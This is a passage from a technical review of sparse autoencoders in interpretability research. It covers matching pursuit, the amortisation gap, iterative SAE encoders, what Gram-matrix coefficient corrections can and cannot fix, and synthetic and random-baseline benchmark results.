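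The figure for linear maps is also a worst case, because the map has to work for every possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one fixed combination and random directions, and proves that plain inner products have an error below ε on every feature, with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no noise and

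d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2p/δ)

Here p is the number of features, and their strengths are at most 1. If every active feature has strength 1, an error below 0.5 is enough to separate active features from absent ones. In the Gemma example, with δ = 0.01, the formula then allows 19 active features. The coherence guarantee would allow only about four for the same random directions, because the largest cosine between any two of them is typically about 0.12.

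Vompa's formula requires many more dimensions when feature strengths vary. If the weakest active feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, ε has to be 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the required number of dimensions is a hundred times larger. Subtracting the strong features before looking for the weak ones reduces this problem.

### Matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit selects latents one at a time and corrects their coefficients as it goes. It starts with an empty set S and a remainder r equal to the activation x, and then repeats these steps:

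1. Take the inner product of r with every decoder direction.
2. Add the latent with the largest absolute inner product to S.
3. Solve G_S z_S = D_Sᵀx for the coefficients of all the latents in S.
4. Set r to x − D_S z_S, the part of the activation that the latents in S don't explain.

The algorithm stops after picking a preset number of latents or when r is small enough. Step 3 applies the Gram-matrix correction to the set S, which grows by one latent each time. This leaves r perpendicular to every direction in S, so the algorithm never picks the same latent twice.

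Take x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8) again, with only d₁ and d₂ in the dictionary. The first readings are 2.6 and 2.2, so the algorithm picks latent 1 and gives it a coefficient of 2.6. The remainder is (0, 0.8), which has inner products of 0 and 0.64 with the two directions, so the algorithm picks latent 2 next. Solving the system for both latents gives coefficients of 2 and 1. The first coefficient falls from 2.6 to 2 because the second latent now accounts for its own part of the activation.

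If d₃ is also in the dictionary, the second step goes wrong. The remainder (0, 0.8) has an inner product of 0.8 with d₃, more than the 0.64 with d₂, so the algorithm picks latent 3 and returns (2.6, 0, 0.8). This code reconstructs x exactly with the right number of latents, but one of them is wrong. No later step fixes this, because the remainder is now zero. Minimising the sum of absolute coefficients would have given the right answer here, since that sum is 3 for (2, 1, 0) and 3.4 for (2.6, 0, 0.8).

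Plain matching pursuit skips step 3, so it leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged. It sets each new latent's coefficient to the inner product of that latent's direction with the remainder. With only d₁ and d₂, two steps give coefficients of (2.6, 0.64) instead of (2, 1), and the remainder is perpendicular only to the latest direction.

Each step of either version computes an inner product with every latent, which takes about as much compute as one pass through an SAE's encoder. Finding 40 active latents therefore takes roughly 40 times as long as one encoder pass, plus the time to solve the small systems.

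### The amortisation gap

An encoder learns one function for all inputs instead of searching for the best code for each input separately. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

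A standard SAE encoder isn't flexible enough, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for a ReLU encoder when any two features can occur together. Suppose the encoder returns the right strength whenever only one feature is present. To also get the strengths right when features i and j occur together, latent i's reading must not change when feature j is added, so latent i's encoder direction must be perpendicular to dⱼ. Since this must hold for every pair, WᵀD would have to be the identity matrix, which has rank p. But the rank of WᵀD can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is less than p.

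The same argument rules out exact coefficients from a TopK encoder, because TopK doesn't change the readings it keeps. If an encoder selects the right latents but gets their strengths wrong, solving the Gram system once for those latents corrects the strengths without a search. O'Neill and colleagues stress that their theorem requires exact recovery of every possible sparse code, so it doesn't show how large the errors are on typical inputs.

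Selecting the right latents is difficult because the evidence for one feature depends on which others are present. When x = 2d₁, latent 2 has a plain reading of 1.2, the same as if feature 2 were present alone at strength 1.2. A bias of −1.2 would switch latent 2 off, but it would also hide feature 2 when it is present at that strength. An iterative method first attributes x to latent 1, which leaves nothing for latent 2 to explain. This effect is called explaining away. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn is as wet as before.

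An encoder can learn to allow for interference that is common in its training data, as Costa and Tolooshams found for latents that often fire together, but new combinations are harder. Suppose feature 2 occurs with feature 1 and with feature 3 in training, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. The encoder then has no examples to learn from when it has to separate features 1 and 3. An algorithm that solves each input from scratch doesn't depend on which combinations appeared in training, although it still depends on a learned dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that such an algorithm, with a dictionary learned for it, beat TopK SAEs on all eight classification datasets they tried with Gemma 2 2B.

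### Measurements of the gap

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average absolute correlation between true and recovered coefficients, where 1 is perfect. The coherence guarantee can't cover this case because no arrangement of 16 directions in eight dimensions has a μ below 0.26, and at that μ the guarantee holds for at most two active features.

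In one test, every method used the true directions. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one. Optimising the code for each input, instead of using an encoder, scored highest, at about 0.75. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding, which also optimises the code for each input during training, beat the others by more than 10% on the coefficients, and its directions were about 10% better than the SAE's. It used about as much computation as an encoder with a hidden layer of 256 units.

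Some of this advantage may instead arise because the true strengths in these data could be negative, and sparse coding can return negative coefficients while an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't. The SAEs also lacked the TopK or JumpReLU rules that are now common. The gap between the standard encoder and encoders with a hidden layer was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions, so it isn't limited to very small problems.

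O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods, each with 16,896 latents, on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small over 406 million tokens. They had a language model describe 500 latents per method and tested how well each description predicted when its latent fired.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 score of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
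| Standard SAE encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer was better on every measure except dead latents. Sparse coding is harder to judge. It used about half as many latents as the SAE, not counting coefficients below 0.00001, but had a higher error and no better descriptions. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it for this scale. So the clearest gain on a language model came from a better one-pass encoder rather than from solving each input separately.

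### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

An analyst can also keep an SAE's decoder and discard its encoder. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described an early test of this in 2024, under the name inference-time optimisation. The team used gradient pursuit, a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit that avoids solving linear systems exactly, which runs poorly on the processors used for neural networks. In step 3, gradient pursuit moves the selected coefficients one step towards the solution of the Gram system and sets any negative ones to zero. Finding the direction of this step takes almost no extra computation, because it consists of the inner products from step 1, restricted to the selected latents.

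On a one-layer language model, replacing the encoder preserved noticeably more of the model's performance for the same number of active latents. The same algorithm did very poorly with a random dictionary, so the learned directions matter too.

The test also let the team compare dictionaries independently of their encoders. A dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 worked best, even when the algorithm could use far fewer latents. This fits the later evidence that SAEs mix features when their L0 is too low.

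For one latent that Google DeepMind examined closely, the coefficients from the encoder and gradient pursuit were highly correlated when the feature was strong but barely correlated when it was weak. The two methods also often chose different latents. The team didn't know whether weak coefficients are mostly noise or one method detects weak features better. Either way, an analyst who corrects the coefficients with the Gram matrix will get different results for weak features depending on how the latents were chosen.

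Stronger algorithms, such as iterative search, might find features that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE partly for this reason, since they thought a language model probably couldn't run such a search to read its own features. Google DeepMind considered this less of a risk when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE. O'Neill and colleagues think that ruling out iterative search is too strict, since a layer's activations already result from many rounds of computation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such iterative algorithms, but the proof doesn't show that trained language models do so.

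### SAEs with iterative encoders

Other researchers use an iterative method during training, so that the dictionary adapts to it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds plain matching pursuit into an SAE called MP-SAE. On four image models, MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. It can also run for more steps after training without increasing the reconstruction error, whereas a TopK SAE's error can rise when K changes.

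The decoder directions of MP-SAE overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, but the ones it selected for the same input overlapped less. The measure of overlap was the Babel function, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and a group of others.

In a synthetic test with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, MP-SAE recovered the hierarchy and the overlaps between siblings when the overlaps were low to moderate. Ordinary SAEs showed absorption, and a Matryoshka SAE gave siblings directions that wrongly opposed each other. But matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption. If a dictionary contains p, c and the blended direction (p + c)/√2, the algorithm picks the blend first for the input p + c, because the blend's inner product with that input is 1.41, while p and c each have an inner product of 1.

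Vompa's IHT-SAE adjusts all the coefficients together. It starts with an ordinary TopK code and repeats the update

z ← TopK(z + η(Dᵀx − Gz))

where η is a learned step size, and any negative coefficients become zero. The bracket is the difference between the actual plain inner products and those that the current code would produce. The method only multiplies by the full Gram matrix, so it doesn't matter that the matrix has no inverse.

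Vompa compared the methods on the image model CLIP and on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, with up to 32 active latents and three random seeds each. The table shows how much of the variance each SAE explained in CLIP and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. Computation is approximate and given relative to one TopK pass.

| Method | Computation | Variance explained, CLIP | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
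|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1 | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 5 | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 steps | 9 | 75.8% | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 17 | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 17 | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four steps achieve most of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B, IHT-SAE hardly helps at four steps and does harm at eight or more, while MP-SAE cuts the added loss by more than half. All the SAEs explain about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, so reconstruction error barely shows this difference. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large feature coefficients in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first, before they can distort the weaker ones. None of these scores measures whether the latents are true features.

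In BeFOND, the method of Vafaii and colleagues, explaining away happens through the interactions between overlapping latents described in the previous section. When Vafaii and colleagues removed these interactions in synthetic data, the learned directions got worse as the features overlapped more. When they kept only the interactions through which latents strengthen one another, nearly the whole dictionary became active.

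On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAEs on classification with a single latent after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion, and overtook them after 50 million. The reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in tokens, because BeFOND takes ten steps per input at evaluation and its decoder updates also require a lot of computation. It also received rescaled activations, which the Gemma Scope SAEs did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better inference.

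Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results from iterative inference on language models as mixed. Consistent with this, their comparison method that trains its decoder with Adam takes 20 steps per input but reached 75.1% accuracy with one latent, while the best SAE with an ordinary encoder reached 77.4%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise found in synthetic tests that replacing an SAE's encoder with an iterative algorithm didn't close the gap, because the decoder directions were wrong.

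## Errors that the Gram matrix cannot correct

If an analyst knows which latents are active and those latents explain the whole activation, the Gram-matrix correction gives the exact coefficients of their decoder directions. These coefficients are the strengths of the true features only if the decoder directions are the true directions, and the analyst can't tell from the Gram matrix whether they are. When an SAE has absorbed or mixed features, the correction can even replace an accurate reading with a wrong one.

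### When the learned directions are mixtures

Let the columns of a matrix F be the true directions and let s contain the true strengths, so x = Fs. Suppose the SAE has learned the right number of directions, but each one is a mixture of true directions: D = FA, where A is an invertible matrix of mixing proportions. Then F = DA⁻¹, and

x = Fs = D(A⁻¹s)

If the columns of D are linearly independent, only one set of coefficients reconstructs x. The correction finds that set, so it returns A⁻¹s instead of s. In a dictionary with more latents than dimensions, the same holds for the latents active on a single input, provided the number of true features they mix equals the number of active latents.

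Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and the activation x = (2.6, 0.8). The SAE may have learned two overlapping features correctly, or it may have mixed two perpendicular ones:

| | Overlapping features, learned correctly | Perpendicular features, second latent mixed |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
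| Plain inner products | 2.6 and 2.2 | 2.6 and 2.2 |
| Corrected coefficients | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| True strengths | 2 and 1 | 2.6 and 0.8 |

In the first case, the correction is exactly right. In the second, it changes the first latent's reading from the correct 2.6 to 2, but brings the second's closer to the truth. The decoder, the Gram matrix and the reconstruction are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case holds. In general, the true features' Gram matrix is A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, and for a suitable A this equals the Gram matrix of any linearly independent set of the same size, so G doesn't limit how much the true features overlap.

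Perpendicular decoder directions don't rule out mixing either. If the SAE's decoder directions are two perpendicular true features rotated by 45° in their plane, G is the identity matrix and the correction changes nothing. But an input with only the first feature, at strength 1, has a reading of 0.71 in absolute value on both latents. As in the rotation argument of Gupte and colleagues, the code keeps all the information, but its individual entries no longer correspond to individual features. The average cosine that *Sparse but Wrong* uses to detect mixing would also miss this error.

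The corrected coefficients can reveal errors in the dictionary that G does not. In the mixed case above, an input with only the second feature is (0, 1), and its corrected coefficients are −0.75 and 1.25. If the dictionary were right and feature strengths were never negative, only noise could produce large negative coefficients. Frequent large negative coefficients therefore suggest mixed directions, a missing feature or a wrong set of active latents. But a dictionary can pass this check and still be wrong, as the absorbed case below shows.

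*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that mixing can be extreme when an SAE may use two latents for one feature. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of one unit vector v. A TopK SAE with K = 2 can reconstruct it from two latents that lie 80° to either side of v. Each has a cosine of only 0.17 with v, and the parts perpendicular to v cancel. For x = v, the correction gives both latents a coefficient of 2.88, which is right for these directions, but neither latent represents v. Removing one of them produces a squared error more than eight times the activation's squared length. A second SAE could do the same in another plane, and its directions would have cosines of only 0.03 with those of the first. The proof shows that such SAEs reconstruct perfectly, but it does not show that training finds them.

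### An absorbed parent

In the earlier example of absorption, the parent "starts with S" has the direction p = (1, 0), the child "short" has the direction c = (0, 1), and the SAE has learned p and (p + c)/√2. On the input p + c, both features have strength 1. The decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71, so the corrected coefficient of the parent latent is

(1 − 0.71 × 1.41) / (1 − 0.5) = 0

| | True strength | Plain inner product | Corrected coefficient |
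|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Child latent | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The correction replaces the parent latent's plain inner product, which was already correct, with a wrong value. The formula treats the child latent's direction as a single feature that happens to overlap with the parent, so it assigns the shared part entirely to the child. If the parent has strength a and the child has strength b, the plain inner product with the parent's direction is always a, but the corrected coefficients are a − b for the parent and √2·b for the child.

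The dual vector of the parent latent is p − c, the same direction the encoder uses to keep the parent latent off when the child is present. Agreement between the SAE's code and the corrected coefficients is therefore not evidence that either is right, since both follow from the same decoder directions.

The plain inner product is exact here only because p and c are perpendicular. If their cosine were 0.3, the plain inner product for the parent would be 1.3, but the corrected coefficient would still be 0. Someone who wants to detect the parent whenever it is present would do better with the plain inner product, though interference would cause more false alarms.

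### Features without a latent of their own

Suppose feature hedging has left an SAE with a single latent whose direction is v₁ + 0.2v₂, scaled to length 1. The Gram matrix is the number 1, so the correction does nothing, and the latent's reading is still about 0.2 on inputs that contain only feature 2.

The correction can also enlarge the error from a missing feature. In a second case, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example are correct, but a third feature along (0.8, −0.6) has no latent. At strength 1, the missing feature adds 0.8 to the first latent's plain reading and nothing to the second's. After the correction, it adds 1.25 to the first coefficient and subtracts 0.75 from the second. The error grows because the missing feature points along the first latent's dual vector, which is longer than that latent's decoder direction.

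Better training on the same loss can't always prevent these errors. *Sparse but Wrong* proves that when an SAE's L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected squared error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

### Tests with known features

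*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark that shows how these errors add up in large dictionaries. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Every activation is a weighted sum of true directions plus a constant vector, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. The average feature has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Two-thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Features also have weaker random correlations, and some are active hundreds of times more often than others.

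Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each: ReLU with a penalty on |zᵢ|, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. Each SAE had 4,096 latents. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, and they used five random seeds per setting. They paired learned and true directions one to one and averaged the absolute cosines between them. They also measured how well each latent's firing detected its best-matching feature.

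The matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, although they reconstructed poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, but the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their directions and firing got worse.

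Matching pursuit accounts for overlap between decoder directions more carefully than a one-pass encoder does, but that evidently isn't enough to learn the right directions, and the extra flexibility may make wrong directions easier to use. However, the benchmark used plain rather than orthogonal matching pursuit, so it doesn't test the full Gram-matrix correction.

No SAE had an average F1 score above about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A higher score is expected, since the probes had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature. But they detected most of these features accurately with a single linear reading each, despite the overlap, so overlap alone doesn't explain the SAEs' errors. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes hedging almost unavoidable.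 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this setup because they think language models have more features than any SAE has latents.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs enough latents and the correct L0. Their data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three features had a cosine above 0.8 with any of the BatchTopK SAE's directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three SAEs recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

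These data are unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B mostly had an L0 of 80 to 225 in 2,304 dimensions, or one active latent for every 10 to 29 dimensions. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again recovered features best. The other three explained most of the variance but recovered features poorly. The table gives the percentage of variance explained and the average cosine between each true feature and its most similar latent.

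| SAE | Variance explained, L0 = 20 | Average cosine, L0 = 20 | Variance explained, L0 = 100 | Average cosine, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 | 84.0% | 0.38 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. They are right in absolute terms, since an SAE can explain 89% of the variance with an average cosine of 0.5. But in their experiments, the SAEs that reconstructed better mostly also recovered more, unlike the matching-pursuit SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

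The two groups also disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which came first in one comparison and last in the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, matched directions differently, and added a training term that reduces dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs. Any of these differences could matter, so the benchmark results aren't yet enough to tell which design recovers features best. Shi and colleagues note that synthetic results establish recovery only for the chosen way of generating data. They also cite a comparison by Chanin in which the best decoder directions and the most accurate firing occurred at different L0 values.

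### Matching latents that never fire

A decoder direction can match a true feature even if its latent never fires when the feature is present. Bal tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), a small single-author preprint, using a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and compared a good one (K = 4) with a degraded one (K = 13). For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature. Bal then presented the feature alone in 500 samples and removed that latent's contribution.

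In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired, so removing them had no effect. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 never fired, and both had absolute cosines above 0.9999 with their features.

Bal's abstract overstates the result by describing the 17 as 77% of the features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.90. The 17 are only the closest available matches, and Bal identifies only one of them as above the threshold. On average, only 11% of the features passed it at K = 13. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control of numerical randomness, 18 of the 22 features passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 had inert latents. The good SAE again had 2 out of 22. The counts for the degraded SAE changed so much between runs that they aren't reliable estimates of how often this happens.

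The two inert matches in the good SAE arose because the matching ignored signs. The network represented features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had a latent along the direction of feature 1 that fired every time that feature was present. The same latent also counted as a near-perfect match for feature 8, but it never fired for that feature because its coefficient can't be negative. A latent that can't detect a feature can still be useful for steering towards it. Subtracting this latent's decoder direction raised the network's output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as it changed the average other output. Bal found five such cases across the two SAEs, with ratios from 143 to 310.

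A Gram-matrix correction that uses only the latents the encoder selected can't fix this error, because the encoder didn't select the latent. The plain inner product would help, since it is strongly negative when feature 8 is present.

Bal concludes that such features can be steered but not monitored through the same latent. The SAE could still have other latents for them. Each feature is present in 5% of samples with a strength between 0 and 1, so if its direction has length 1, leaving it out would add about 0.017 to the average squared error, and leaving out two would add about 0.033. The SAEs with K = 4 had an average error of only 0.011, so other latents must have been reconstructing these features. Matching with signed cosines might have found them.

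Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by eight texts that contain it and eight that don't. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine above 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. Seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the closest decoder direction is sometimes a poor guide to what a latent represents.

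### Trained SAEs against random dictionaries

Researchers cannot compare decoder directions with a language model's true features, but they can check whether those directions do better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three partly random versions. The first kept its decoder directions random, the second trained each decoder direction but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above, and the third kept its encoder random. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

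| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of classifiers with one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization also scored 0.88 for automatic descriptions of its latents, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they don't present this as a rejection of SAEs.

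The autoencoder in the second row is less random than it looks. They calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its latents could exactly match a given true direction. But a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. This is nearly 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in this space, so training could still have given each latent a substantial part of a true feature. The encoder could also change freely during training.

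The fully random decoder is a cleaner baseline, and it did much worse on reconstruction and editing. Its classifiers did almost as well as the trained SAE's, probably because they use only the encoder's output. Across the three layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of classification and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. The remaining comparisons are only weak evidence of no difference, because they used three seeds each.

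Random dictionaries are also a useful check on the Gram-matrix correction. The directions in a random dictionary overlap almost as little as possible, and when the active latents are known, the correction computes their coefficients as accurately as it does for a trained dictionary. Low overlap and accurate coefficients are therefore not evidence that the directions represent anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) recommends random baselines as a routine part of SAE evaluation.

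Some tests separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match corresponding items, for example in formal mathematics, and gives rare latents more weight. A trained SAE did significantly better than a random encoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. This is good evidence that training produces informative firing patterns, but the test doesn't involve the decoder directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) isolates the decoder directions with a control that shuffles them among the latents of a trained SAE and leaves the encoder unchanged. The shuffled SAE should score far below the original on a test that depends on correct decoder directions.

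### What further evidence could repair

Labels can undo mixing for features someone has identified. Since s = Az, each true strength is a weighted sum of the corrected coefficients, and a regression on labelled examples can estimate the weights. In the absorbed case, the parent's strength is the parent latent's coefficient plus 0.71 times the child latent's, which gives the correct value of 1 on p + c. But anyone with enough labels could train a probe directly on the activations, and most people use SAEs partly to find features they haven't thought to label.

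Measuring how often latents fire together (co-activation) requires no labels. If two latents have a high decoder cosine but never fire together, the cause may be absorption, but the latents may also cover different parts of one circular feature or represent related concepts such as "dog" and "cat". To test for absorption, an analyst can check whether the supposed parent concept is present in the texts on which the supposed child latent fires. This takes far fewer labels than training a probe for every feature.

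Interventions test what the language model uses. They provided the strongest evidence that the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B had absorbed the first-letter direction. But an effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction is a single feature, because mixed and partly random directions can also change the output in useful ways.

Comparing training runs is of limited help in finding the active latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the codes often differ between runs even when the dictionaries appear relatively stable.

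| Fault | What the Gram-matrix correction does | What further evidence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between correct directions | Removes the interference if the active latents are known and explain the activation, but amplifies noise when directions are nearly parallel | Interventions can show which vector to add when steering |
| Unknown set of active latents | Nothing, because it needs the set as an input | A sparse search can propose a set, and labels can help to choose between sets that fit equally well |
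| Splitting | Separates pieces with clearly different directions, but can't divide a total reliably between near-duplicates or show which pieces belong together | Firing patterns can suggest groups, and interventions can test whether the pieces have the same effect |
| Absorption | Makes the parent's reading worse by assigning the shared part to the child | Co-activation can flag suspicious pairs, and labels and interventions can confirm them |
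| Hedging | Leaves the mixture in place | Labelled inputs on which the two features occur separately can reveal it, and a wider SAE or a higher L0 may reduce it |
| Missing features | Assigns part of the missing feature to other latents, sometimes more than the plain inner products do | Labels can train a probe for a known concept, and interventions on the unexplained part of the activation can show whether the model uses it |
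| Latents that don't fire | Nothing if the latent isn't in the active set | Labelled inputs can reveal the silence, signed inner products can detect opposite features, and interventions can show whether the direction still steers |
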